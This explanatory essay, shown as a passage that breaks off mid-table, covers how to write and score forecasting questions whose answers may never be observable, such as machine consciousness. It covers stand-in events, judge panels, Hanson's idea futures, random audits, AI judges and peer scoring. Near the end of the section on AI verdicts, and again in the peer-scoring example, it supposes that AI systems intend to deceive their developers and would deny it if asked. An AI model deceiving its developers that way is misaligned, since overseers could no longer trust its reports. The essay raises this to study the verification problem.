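# Writing forecasting questions about propositions that may never be verified

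## Why some forecasting questions cannot be settled by looking at the outcome

In judgmental forecasting, a group of people each estimate the probability that the answer to a question about the future is "yes". At the deadline, the organiser checks what happened and scores them. Forecasters have applied the method to elections, epidemics, wars and economic data. It is hard to use when nobody can observe the answer at the deadline, which is the case for many of the questions people most want a probability for.

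Looking at the outcome cannot settle the question "Will an AI system be conscious before 2035?", although anyone can give it a probability now. A forecaster who answers 20% finds a yes about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. Suppose that when the organiser comes to settle the question on 1 January 2035, a widely used system talks fluently about its own feelings. Some neuroscientists think it has them, while others think it has learned to produce the sentences of people who have them. Both groups have seen the same evidence, and the organiser has no other test to use. There may well be a fact of the matter, but the organiser cannot pay forecasters according to it without a way to find out what it is.

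The target proposition is the claim one wants a probability for, whether or not anyone can ever check it. In this case, it is that at least one AI system is conscious before 2035. The resolution criteria are the written rule for which observation settles the question and how. For "Will it rain at Heathrow tomorrow?" the two nearly coincide, since the criteria can refer to the airport's rain gauge. No instrument measures machine consciousness, so the criteria for that question will have to refer to something else.

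### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

Forecasters mostly meet such questions in two settings. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, users enter probabilities, which the site combines into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the forecast, so a share that pays $1 and trades at 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Both depend on the resolution criteria, which Metaculus likens to a legal contract. Metaculus advises question writers to ask about tangible facts rather than matters of opinion. It gives "When will the United States collapse?" as a poor question and suggests asking instead about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Anyone will be able to look up that score, but it doesn't quite answer the original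 question.

A common way to grade a forecast once the outcome is known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (r − o)², where r is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. The last column shows her expected score for each possible report, which is 0.7 times the score if the event happens plus 0.3 times the score if it does not.

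| Report | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, and whose penalty is the squared gap between her forecast and the outcome, does best by reporting 70%. The same holds for any belief p, because if she reports r, her expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports her belief. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking rules lack it. If the penalty were the gap itself rather than its square, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a false 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate.

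In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, Lehmann (2025) notes that honest reporting is the best strategy only for a risk-neutral forecaster, who cares about her average reward and not its spread. A risk-averse forecaster may shift her forecast towards 50%, where the score is the same whatever happens.

Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. A score on one question means little, however. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that each question yields only one yes or no, so it takes outcomes on many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one.

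All of this requires a value for the outcome, o. Suppose the organiser will learn the outcome only with some probability q, and pays nothing otherwise. Misreporting then costs the forecaster q(r − p)² on average. Lehmann notes that even a small q preserves the incentive to report honestly, provided q is constant. For example, an organiser could ask for forecasts on whether ten studies will replicate, repeat only one, and pay according to its result. If q = 0, misreporting costs the forecaster nothing. She may still tell the truth out of decency, but she no longer has a financial reason to spend time on research.

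Scoring forecasts against the outcome can also fail when the organiser's chance of learning the answer depends on what the answer is. Suppose a discovery could prove that a machine is conscious, but nothing could prove that all machines are unconscious, and the organiser will void the question (cancel it, so that nobody gains or loses) if no proof turns up. Forecasters are then scored only if the answer is yes, so their best report is 100% whatever they believe. Metaculus warns question writers against questions that can realistically end only in a yes or an annulment.

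### Five obstacles

The missing outcome can be missing for quite different reasons.

Experts have no agreed test for consciousness. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to the way a system broadcasts information among its parts, so software of the right design might be conscious. Integrated information theory ties it to the physical causal structure of the hardware, so the same software running on an ordinary chip would not be. Supporters of the two theories could have a machine's complete design and still disagree about whether it is conscious, because they disagree about what to measure.

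Deceptive intent raises a different difficulty. Most people roughly agree that intending to deceive means saying something you believe is false so that someone else will believe it. An observer can record that an AI system made a false statement, but the statement could come from an error, a habit picked up in training, or a plan to deceive. The difference lies in the system's inner state. Asking the system does not help much, since its honesty is in question.

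Some questions cannot be settled because nobody recorded the fact, even though it could have been observed. Bosse and colleagues had an expert forecaster check 100 machine-written questions by hand, and three needed to be annulled for lack of data. In one case, a US government shutdown had halted the data collection. In the other two, the sources named in the criteria did not publish the figures. Annulment is not rare among questions written by people either. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to the same paper.

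Questions about the effects of a decision depend on what would have happened under a different decision, which nobody can observe. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use the example of a national mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States either imposes one or does not, and afterwards only the death toll under that choice can be counted. For this reason, they argue, forecasters of policy effects can rarely be scored objectively. A claim that some safety measure averted an AI disaster has the same problem.

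Finally, the outcome may come too late to reward forecasters, or may leave none alive to be rewarded. Karger and colleagues mention the number of people whom pandemics will kill over the next century, a forecast that nobody alive today can expect to be paid for. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, describes the study of threats to humanity's survival as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies" for the long-run outcome. The problem is worse when the event itself would prevent any reward, because, as Gil (2021) writes in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, "Dead people can't get paid". A forecaster who puts a 10% chance on the end of the world will be scored only if the world survives, and in that case a forecast of zero would have scored best.

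Lehmann sorts unverifiable information by who observes it and when. The "respondent" is the person giving the report, and the "asker" is whoever wants it.

| Who observes the answer | Lehmann's examples | Can the asker score reports against the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the respondent, ever | Side effects a patient felt in a drug trial; the effects of a policy; very long-term outcomes | No |
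| The respondent has information now, and the asker sees the outcome later | Demand for a product next quarter | Yes, after a wait |
| The respondent observed it in the past, and nobody can observe it now | A witness's memory of a crime | No |
| The asker will see it, but by then the reward is worthless | A firm's bankruptcy; a global catastrophe | Only in the futures where disaster did not strike |

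The second row is ordinary forecasting, which Lehmann regards as the exception among the things people want to know. The scheme helps show when an outcome-based reward will fail, but it is coarse for a question writer. Its first row includes policy effects and far-off events, and would have to include machine consciousness and deceptive intent too. These need different remedies, since one can wait for a far-off event. Lehmann's model also assumes that respondents have received some signal of the truth, however noisy. With deceptive intent, the AI system may have such a signal while forecasters have only its outward behaviour to go on. Machine consciousness is a loose fit because nobody has shown that anyone's impressions of it track the truth at all.

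### Not yet verified and never verifiable

A question can stay open for a very long time even when delay is the only one of these obstacles it faces. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and for 167 years nobody could prove or refute it. Mathematicians nevertheless agreed on what would count as a proof and could reject a bad one. When the eminent mathematician Michael Atiyah presented an attempted proof in 2018, many researchers were sceptical, as Science News reported in *Here's why we care about attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis*, and the problem stayed open.

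On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked the logic, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem proved matched the statement specialists had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

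Forecasters could then see how they had done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Metaculus forecast for a solution was 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July, though many users do not update their predictions. Forecasters did far better at predicting whether the hypothesis was true. In late 2024, the community prediction on Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, which counts only if the hypothesis is settled by 2100, was 92%. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0064 if the answer is yes.

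Forecasts about machine consciousness cannot be settled by looking at the outcome unless researchers first agree on a test. They may do so, and the question would then change from "never verifiable" to "not yet verified". A writer can check which description fits a question today by trying to describe an observation that people on both sides would accept as decisive. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis when it was proposed in 1859, because either a proof or a counterexample would settle it.

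### When the wording is at fault

A forecasting question can remain open after the underlying fact is settled. The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but announced no award of the $1 million prize for the problem. Its rules concern broad acceptance, founded on human understanding, as well as correctness. A question on whether the hypothesis is true can therefore be answered now, but one on whether the institute will pay remains open. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter still, requiring that the AI solve one of the institute's prize problems independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. Alpöge helped to steer the proof and released it as computer code, so it does not meet the publication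 requirement and probably does not meet the independence requirement.

Gil calls a question misaligned when its literal wording departs in this way from what the asker cares about. Tradesports, a prediction market, offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so Tradesports settled the contract as "no". Gil argues that who loses from such a gap depends on whether forecasters see it coming. If they do, their forecasts factor in whether the department will confirm a launch, and the asker learns less about missiles. Otherwise, the asker gets the forecast she wanted, but forecasters who correctly predicted a launch lose money.

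The guide *Best practices for question writing* includes four common faults of wording:

- Ambiguity: a key term has several meanings, as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) does.
- Underspecification: the criteria leave a possible result without a verdict, as when software beats people at transcribing business meetings but not other speech.
- Spurious resolution: an event fits the words and misses the intention, as when a warship accidentally runs down a fishing boat and settles a question about deadly incidents in the contested South China Sea.
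- Trivial pathways: the answer turns on something beside the point, as when the date of a superhuman Angry Birds program depends on whether anyone bothers to build one.

Careful drafting can fix these faults, but it cannot supply an outcome. In the consciousness question, the writer can define "AI system" and name a time zone for the deadline, but there will still be no observation that corresponds to "conscious". Defining that word too, perhaps as a score on a published checklist, removes the ambiguity but misaligns the question with what the writer wanted to know. Gil thinks this trade-off may sometimes justify leaving a question loose and trusting an arbiter to follow its spirit.

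Question writers have four ways to handle a question when no observable outcome can settle it. They can resolve it on a stand-in event, which is an observable event they expect to correlate with the truth of the target proposition, such as the passage of a law protecting the welfare of AI systems. They can use panel resolution, in which one or more named judges decide the answer. They can use peer scoring, which scores forecasters by comparing their reports with one another. They can also write a conditional question, which counts only if a stated condition is met, such as researchers agreeing on a test for consciousness by 2035, and is otherwise void.

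## Theory: what forecasts of stand-in events and panel verdicts reveal

Suppose a question writer wants the probability that at least one AI system is conscious before 2035, but instead asks forecasters whether any national legislature will pass a law protecting the welfare of AI systems by then. Anyone can check whether such a law passed. To infer the probability of consciousness from the forecast, the question writer would also need to estimate how likely the law would be if some AI system were conscious, and how likely if none were.

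### The stand-in formula

Write T for the target proposition and E for the stand-in event. The hit rate, h, is the probability of E if T is true. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability of E if T is false. The law can pass in a world with a conscious machine, which has probability hP(T), or in a world without one, which has probability f(1 − P(T)). Adding the two gives

P(E) = hP(T) + f(1 − P(T))

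Suppose h = 0.5 and f = 0.2. Legislators are then more likely to act if some machine is conscious, but they may also protect machines that feel nothing, perhaps because voters have grown fond of them. A forecaster who puts 30% on T should report 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.29, or 29%, which is close to 30% only by coincidence. A forecaster who is 90% sure of T should report only 47%, which means she still thinks the law will probably fail. At these rates, someone certain that T is false would report 20% and someone certain that it is true would report 50%, so forecasts can range only from 20% to 50%, whatever the forecaster believes about machine consciousness.

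A reader who wants to recover the belief in T can run the formula backwards:

P(T) = (P(E) − f) / (h − f)

The implied probability of T depends heavily on the rates. A forecast of 29% for the law implies 27% for T if h = 0.4 and f = 0.25, but 38% if h = 0.6 and f = 0.1. Two forecasters with these different views of the legislature could both forecast 29% and appear to agree about consciousness.

Dividing by h − f also magnifies errors. When the gap between the rates is 0.3, an error of 3 points in the forecast of E becomes an error of 10 points in the implied belief about T, and when the gap is 0.15, it becomes 20 points. The result can even be impossible. A forecast of 15% with h = 0.5 and f = 0.2 implies a probability of −17% for T, so the reader can at least tell that the forecasters had other rates in mind.

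Researchers can calculate h and f for some stand-ins. Suppose T is that a published psychological effect is real and E is that a repeat of the study finds it. A researcher can design the repeat to detect a real effect of the expected size 90% of the time and to report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. With h = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a belief of 50% in the effect gives a forecast of 47.5%, and the forecast of E is almost as good as a forecast of T. In the consciousness example, h and f are matters of opinion, because nobody can count how often legislatures have protected conscious machines or unconscious ones. The organiser can ask forecasters for h and f, but can't score the answers without knowing whether T is true. The answers are still useful because they help to separate disagreement about machines from disagreement about legislatures.

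### Choosing an informative stand-in

Once the deadline passes, everyone learns whether E happened and can revise their belief in T. By Bayes' rule, the first forecaster's belief rises from 30% to 0.15/0.29 = 52% if the law passes, and falls to 0.15/0.71 = 21% if it does not. Weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, the revised beliefs average 30%, because a forecaster who expected the news to raise her belief on balance should have raised it already. A useful measure must therefore ignore the direction of the change, so we define the informativeness of a stand-in as the expected size of the change it makes to belief in T. When h is larger than f, this equals 2P(T)(1 − P(T))(h − f), or about 13 percentage points in the example.

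The table compares four stand-ins for someone who starts with a belief of 30% in T.

| h | f | Forecast of E | Belief in T if E happens | Belief in T if not | Expected change, in points | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 25% | 72% | 16% | 21 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 29% | 52% | 21% | 13 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 29.5% | 41% | 26% | 6 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 90% | 29.6% | 0.8 | 1% |

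The event in the bottom row would be close to conclusive. An example is a machine making a dramatic, unprompted plea that convinces nearly every sceptic. Such an event makes a poor stand-in because it will almost certainly not happen, and its absence doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

The last column uses a measure from McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, who looked for early indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They measure a change of belief by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a belief that moves from b to a, it is

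a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

They calculate this for the belief after a yes and the belief after a no, then average the two results, weighted by the probability of each answer. The average is the improvement a forecaster expects in her logarithmic score (another proper scoring rule) on T from learning E. They then divide it by the improvement she would expect from learning T itself, which is the maximum possible. The division matters for improbable targets. If a forecaster gives extinction a one-in-a-million probability, she can consistently expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever seeing evidence that raises her belief to 0.1%, so without the division every indicator would look useless to her. Even after the division, the best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms reached only 0.28% of the maximum, as judged by the study's superforecasters (forecasters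 with strong records of accuracy).

A writer can sometimes combine weak stand-ins into a better one. McCaslin and colleagues observe that joining conditions with "and" suits signals that usually accompany the target but often occur without it. Suppose two such signals each have h = 0.9 and f = 0.4, and are independent given T. Requiring both gives h = 0.81 and f = 0.16, which widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.65. "Or" suits signals that seldom mislead but often fail to appear. Two of these, each with h = 0.4 and f = 0.05, combine to give h = 0.64 and f just under 0.1. These gains depend largely on the signals being independent. If the same lobby drafted two bills, the second would add little to the first. Tetlock accordingly recommends clusters of short-run indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another.

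### What forecasters study, and who can interfere

Paying forecasters on E gives them a reason to study E, but only part of that incentive carries over to T. Before doing any research, the forecaster with a 30% belief in T expects a Brier score of 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.206 on the law question. If she learned for certain whether T is true, she would report 50% if it were true and 20% if it were false, and her expected score would improve only to 0.187. If the organiser could score her on T directly, the same discovery would improve her expected score from 0.21 to zero. The law question therefore gives her 9% of the incentive to find out about consciousness that direct scoring would, and in general the share is (h − f)². Learning how the legislature would vote would improve her expected score by the full 0.206, so she has much more reason to read about coalition politics than about neuroscience.

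Lobbying can also change the answer to the law question, which it could not do to the original question about consciousness. Suppose that whenever the law would otherwise have failed, a campaign group has a 50% chance of pushing it through, whether or not any machine is conscious. The hit rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the false-alarm rate from 0.2 to 0.6. The forecaster with a 30% belief in T should now report 64.5%, and the stand-in is only half as informative as before. This can happen even if the campaigners have not bet on the question, though a large bet would give them another motive.

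Readers can misinterpret a forecast even if the forecasters are right. A newspaper that reports the 29% as "the chance of conscious AI" has mistaken P(E) for P(T). The error is easy to miss while the two numbers are close, but it shows when the forecast moves. If a party that favours AI welfare wins an election and both rates rise by 0.2, the forecast goes from 29% to 49% even though no one has learned anything about machines. Readers can guard against this by asking, each time the forecast moves, whether the news was about T or about the two rates.

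### A panel's verdict as a stand-in

The organiser could instead ask a panel of judges whether T is true. The stand-in event is then a yes from the panel, which has its own hit rate and false-alarm rate, so the same formula applies.

Suppose that three judges err independently, that each says yes with probability 0.7 if T is true and 0.2 if it is false, and that the majority decides. If T is true, the chance that all three say yes is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The panel's hit rate is the sum, 0.784. The same calculation with 0.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.104. If a reader starts out 30% confident that T is true, a yes from a single judge raises that confidence to 60%, and a yes from the panel raises it to 76%. Five such judges would do better, with a hit rate of 0.837 and a false-alarm rate of 0.058.

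If whatever misleads one judge misleads them all, the panel's rates stay at 0.7 and 0.2, and three judges are no more informative than one. Most real panels are presumably somewhere between this and full independence. If the three share a single reading of the evidence half the time and judge independently otherwise, the rates are 0.742 and 0.152. Three neuroscientists who all accept global workspace theory would look at the same features of a machine and could all be wrong for the same reason. Their agreement wouldn't show whether this had happened, because judges who share a mistake agree as readily as judges who are right.

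Majority voting also exaggerates the judges' caution. Suppose that each judge demands so much evidence that she says yes only 40% of the time when T is true, and 5% of the time when it is false. A panel of three independent judges would say yes only 35% of the time when T is true, and less than 1% of the time when it is false. A yes from this panel would be very strong evidence for T, but a no would lower belief in T slightly less than a no from a single member. Many scholars think the burden of proof on machine consciousness lies with those who say yes, so we should expect a panel on that question to say no.

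### Forecasting the judges

A forecaster paid according to a panel's verdict does best by reporting the probability that the panel will say yes. If she thinks T is 70% likely to be true but sees only a 20% chance that the panel will say yes, she should report 20%. As with the legislature, she will increasingly research whatever affects the outcome, in this case the judges' publications, temperaments and friends.

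The problem is worst if the organiser names judges whose views are already known. A philosopher who has argued for decades that only living things can be conscious will say no whatever the machines are like, so her hit rate and false-alarm rate are both close to zero, and a forecast of her verdict contains no information about T. Organisers often try to be fair by appointing one known believer, one known sceptic and one neutral person. Under majority rule, the first two cancel each other's votes and the neutral judge decides every case. A "balanced" panel of three is therefore no more accurate than the neutral judge alone, with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 in the example. If the organiser promises to appoint the judges later, forecasters will try to predict the appointments.

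Organisers can remove some of this guessing by changing the question. Some judges are more generous than others, so people forecasting a numerical rating, such as the value an organisation has created, must work out whether a given judge marks high or low. If the organiser instead asks for the ratio between two organisations' values, a judge's habit of marking everything high cancels out.

Judges may also read the forecasts before they rule. Ozzie Gooen, who researches forecasting methods, defends this in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*. In Gooen's model, forecasters gather information over some years and share it in comments, and an evaluator then reads it all and gives a probability as the verdict. If the forecast has settled at 60%, an evaluator who investigates further might end up at 90% or at 30%. But if the 60% was well calibrated, meaning that things given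 60% turn out true 60% of the time, the possible verdicts must average 60%. For the forecasters, the extra investigation only makes their reward more of a gamble. Gooen concludes that an evaluator need only take in roughly what the forecasters knew and check that their forecast was reasonably calibrated, which takes much less work than trying to improve on it.

The argument depends on the forecasters having done honest work, and an evaluator who relies on them too heavily removes their reason to do it. Suppose the price in a market is 60, while an evaluator working alone would on average arrive at 30. If she ignores the price, a trader who sells at 60 expects to make 30 points. If she gives the price nine-tenths of the weight in her verdict, the expected verdict is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57, and the same trader expects to make 3. If she adopts the price as her verdict, the trader makes nothing,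 and the verdict will match the price whatever it is. Gooen accepts that calibration can't be taken for granted. When nobody can verify the target, the evaluator can't check the forecasters' calibration on it and can only look at their record on other questions. A simple precaution is to have the evaluator write down a verdict before seeing the forecasts, and to publish both that verdict and the final one.

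### Hanson's idea futures

The most thorough early design for betting on verdicts comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) argued that academics are rewarded for being popular with their peers rather than for being right, and proposed a market in scientific claims, called "idea futures", that would reward being right. One of the paper's imagined cases is Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915. Nearly everyone rejected it, and Wegener died in 1930, some three decades before geologists took it seriously. Under Hanson's scheme, Wegener could have opened a market on the theory, to be judged by an official body of geologists a century later, and offered a small bet at odds implying a 20% chance that it was right. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against it or leave the odds unchanged.

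In this market, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if the claim is true and the other worth $10 if it is false. The bank takes no risk, because the pair is always worth $10. Traders then buy and sell the coupons separately, and if the "true" coupon sells for $3.20, the market probability is 32%. At the end, judges give each answer a percentage rather than a yes or no, so a verdict 98% in favour of the claim makes the "true" coupon worth $9.80.

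Hanson expected that the judges would rarely be needed. Their fee comes out of the coupons' value, so traders have a reason to "settle out of court" by selling their coupons before the judging date. If the evidence is still unclear on that date, the judges can spend part of the fee and postpone the verdict. Hanson also saw delay as a safeguard, because a judge will find it hard to cheat once the right answer is obvious to everyone.

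Several safeguards concern the judges. Different organisations may judge the same claim in separate markets, so traders can choose whom to trust, and a lasting price difference between those markets would be a public estimate of the judges' bias. Organisers could draw jurors by lot from a large population with no stake in the matter. This avoids relying on named experts whose views are already known, but the jurors would need training. In an "appeals" market, traders would bet on what a later, better-funded group would decide. The organisers would bet part of the first judges' fee on those judges' verdict in that market, so the judges would lose money if the appeal were likely to go against them.

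This moves the bet from the truth of a claim to what competent judges will eventually agree on. Hanson acknowledges this and leaves aside whether the opinion people would reach with unlimited evidence and debate is the same as the truth. Peer review also relies on someone's judgment, so Hanson wants betting compared with the existing arbiters of science rather than an ideal one. The reason to expect agreement comes partly from decision theory. Two ideal reasoners who start out far apart, neither of them completely certain, will eventually agree if they keep observing the same relevant evidence. But the evidence may stop being relevant, as it would between theorists of consciousness who disagree about what to measure.

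Hanson lists the nature of consciousness, along with religion and morals, among questions that are hard to resolve. One remedy is to let judges answer that a question is too vague to judge. Traders can then bet on the other answers, with their bets counting only if the judges choose one of those answers. Hanson notes that this fails if opinions never converge and it never becomes clear that they won't, because the judges can then neither decide nor give up. A deadline would force them to answer, but it might fall just before the evidence came in.

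Long waits also weaken the incentive. Traders need not live to see the verdict, since they can sell to someone younger, just as a fifty-year-old can sell a forty-year bond. But the profit from being right is spread over many years. A trader who pays 20 cents for a coupon she values at 30 expects to gain 50%, but over fifty years that is about 0.8% a year on top of what the money would have earned anyway. Hanson adds that a patient trader could keep the price wrong and wait for better-informed but less patient opponents to give up.

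Some 25 years after first working on the idea, Hanson offered a simpler version in the Overcoming Bias post *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*. Research funders would subsidise bets on what the academic consensus on a question will be in a century or two, conditional on a strong consensus existing by then. The bets could cover abstract questions, because academics are practised at discussing them in terms that hold across long periods. Hanson concedes that there would be politics over who qualifies to judge. A reader's comment raises a more awkward problem, which is that bets on the consensus at a fixed date would encourage researchers to hide data and publish false results. Hanson's original paper had treated such interference as a smaller danger for questions about nature, since nobody can change nature, but these bets depend on a consensus, which people can change.

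Others have since tested the betting half of the proposal. People traded on which of 21 social-science experiments, published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015, would hold up when a team of researchers repeated them. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) reports that the market predicted the results well and treats this as a vindication of Hanson. This supports the claim that markets can gather what people know about a scientific result, but it doesn't test the judges, since the repeated experiments settled the bets.

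### Random audits

Thorough judging is expensive, so Hanson proposed an audit lottery, in which a market, even one with a single question, gambles its funds for a chance to pay a judge. Suppose a market holds only $10, the rules allow judges at most 10% of its funds, and the cheapest competent judge charges $5. The market bets the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If it loses, every coupon becomes worthless and no one needs a verdict. If it wins, every coupon is worth five times as much, and 10% of the pot covers the judge's $5 fee.

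An organiser with many questions can have a random sample of them judged instead. Gooen gives the example of a reviewer, Samantha, whose ratings of research papers everyone trusts but who can't read them all. Forecasters predict her ratings of 100 papers, and she then rates ten picked at random. With so few to read, she might spend 40 hours on each instead of four. Researchers have since tried a version of this with a real evaluator. Hanson has suggested a similar scheme in which historians of science would assess a random few of today's papers in about thirty years, and people would trade on the rankings in the meantime.

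Auditing at random keeps honest reporting optimal. If the organiser checks each claim with probability q, a forecaster who believes p and reports r adds q(r − p)² to her expected penalty, which is smallest at r = p for any q above zero. Lehmann points out that when the organiser scores reports against the truth, honest reporting is best whatever the other forecasters do, an advantage over schemes that pay forecasters for agreeing with one another.

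Auditing only some claims weakens the incentive, though. Suppose forecasters lose $100 for each full point of Brier score. If every claim is checked, a forecaster who reports a probability 20 percentage points away from her true belief loses an extra $4 on average. If one claim in ten is audited, she loses an extra 40 cents. The reward for research shrinks in the same proportion, so an afternoon's reading that would have saved her $30 in penalties now saves $3 on average, and she will probably not do it. The organiser can restore the original incentive by making the penalty ten times as large on audited claims. For a risk-neutral forecaster, this gives the same incentive as checking everything. Most people dislike the added risk, which Hanson regards as the main limit on audit lotteries, since most people value a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion dollars less than a one-in-a-thousand chance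 of a thousand dollars.

The draw must also be independent of the forecasts, so an organiser can't audit suspicious-looking forecasts more often. Suppose forecasts of 90% or more are audited with probability 0.2, and more moderate ones with probability 0.05. A forecaster who believes 90% and says so expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. If she reports 80%, her expected Brier score is slightly worse, but her expected penalty falls to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so she'll understate her belief. Checks that depend on the truth of the claim distort forecasts in a different way, which matters most for conditional questions.

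Audits are useful only when a decisive check exists but is too expensive to run on every claim, such as repeating an experiment or reading an AI system's complete records. An organiser with a hundred claims about machine consciousness could pick ten at random and spend heavily on investigating each, but would still have only the judges' opinions.

### Leaving the verdict to AI

AI systems already resolve ordinary forecasting questions. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to generate 1,499 questions and, several months later, to resolve them. FutureSearch, the company behind the project, found that agents have trouble with questions that require proof that something did *not* happen.

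Gooen has also suggested using AI systems to judge vaguer questions. Instead of asking whether people will "generally consider" a project a failure, a writer could ask whether a particular AI system will call it one, averaged over 20 runs. Such a judge costs little, stays available, and gives much the same answer to everyone. Forecasters can test how it would rule by giving it invented news from the future. This removes most of the guessing about the judge's personality, but it doesn't make the verdict more accurate, because 20 runs of one system share the same errors, like a panel whose members are all wrong together. Forecasters also have less to discover when they can consult the judge in advance. If the system's answer on machine consciousness depends mainly on how its developer trained it, and hardly on news, forecasters can look up the verdict and the market will merely repeat it.

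A more ambitious proposal from Gooen is to postpone the verdict until artificial general intelligence exists. The question would resolve upon that event rather than on a set date, and either the AI or a group of people using it would then work out the answer. Gooen reasons that any world with such a system could be much better than ours at answering hard questions. If so, the hit rate in the formula would be higher, and the false-alarm rate lower, than any present panel's.

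Even a very capable AI might give only a probability as its verdict, but the organiser can still score forecasts against it. If the verdict is 80%, each forecaster's penalty can be the squared distance between her forecast and 0.8. She then does best by reporting the verdict she expects on average.

A forecaster who trusts a future judge can estimate its verdict even if the judge is much cleverer than she is, because her best estimate is her own current probability. If she knew that a wiser judge would say 60% on average, she would have no grounds for believing 30% herself. The objection that nobody can predict what someone much cleverer will conclude has more force when the forecaster doubts the judge, because she then has to estimate its biases with no past verdicts to learn from.

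The lack of feedback is harder to overcome. Until the event happens, nobody learns who forecasts well, so the organiser can't give more weight to the better forecasters, and forecasters can't learn from their mistakes. The reward may come decades late or, if the arrival of such systems goes badly, not at all. It would also be hard to decide when the event had happened, because "artificial general intelligence" is ambiguous. The forecast would need another stand-in or panel to determine when the judge had arrived.

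Some targets require the AI to judge itself. Let T be the claim that the leading AI systems mean to deceive their developers, and suppose that one of those systems gives the verdict. An honest system will say no if T is false, and a deceptive system will also say no if T is true. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are therefore both close to zero, however capable the judge is, and its verdict shouldn't change our belief in T. A system from another developer could judge instead, but it might share the fault it is supposed to detect if it was trained in a similar way on similar data.

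## Theory: scoring forecasters against one another

Peer scoring needs neither a stand-in event nor a panel of judges, because the organiser compares forecasters' reports only with one another. But it gives forecasters a reason to report what they expect others to report, even when they believe something different.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme is output agreement, which rewards two people when their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in 2004 in an online game that showed the same picture to two strangers and gave them points when both typed the same word. The game collected labels for more than 100 million images. Some prediction markets similarly settle disputes by rewarding token holders who vote with the majority.

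Output agreement discourages people from sharing what only they know. Lehmann imagines a player who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" because she doubts her partner will recognise the species. John Maynard Keynes described the same incentive in 1936, when he compared the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest. Readers of the newspaper pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the reader whose choices are closest to the average wins a prize. A sensible reader ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same.

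Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which people give the answer that follows from their common knowledge. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that nobody can gain by abandoning alone. Common knowledge is narrower than what everybody knows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. It becomes common knowledge when one of them says it aloud, because everyone then knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

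Two people can even be certain of the truth and both report the opposite. Waggoner and Chen give an abstract example, which applies equally well to two analysts who must say whether an AI system's false statement was an error or a deception. Each earns $1 if their answers match and nothing if they don't. The table shows the three possible situations.

| Situation | Probability | Truth | What the first analyst can tell | What the second analyst can tell |
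|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Error | It is A | It is A or B |
| B | 35% | Deception | It is B or C | It is A or B |
| C | 25% | Deception | It is B or C | It is C |

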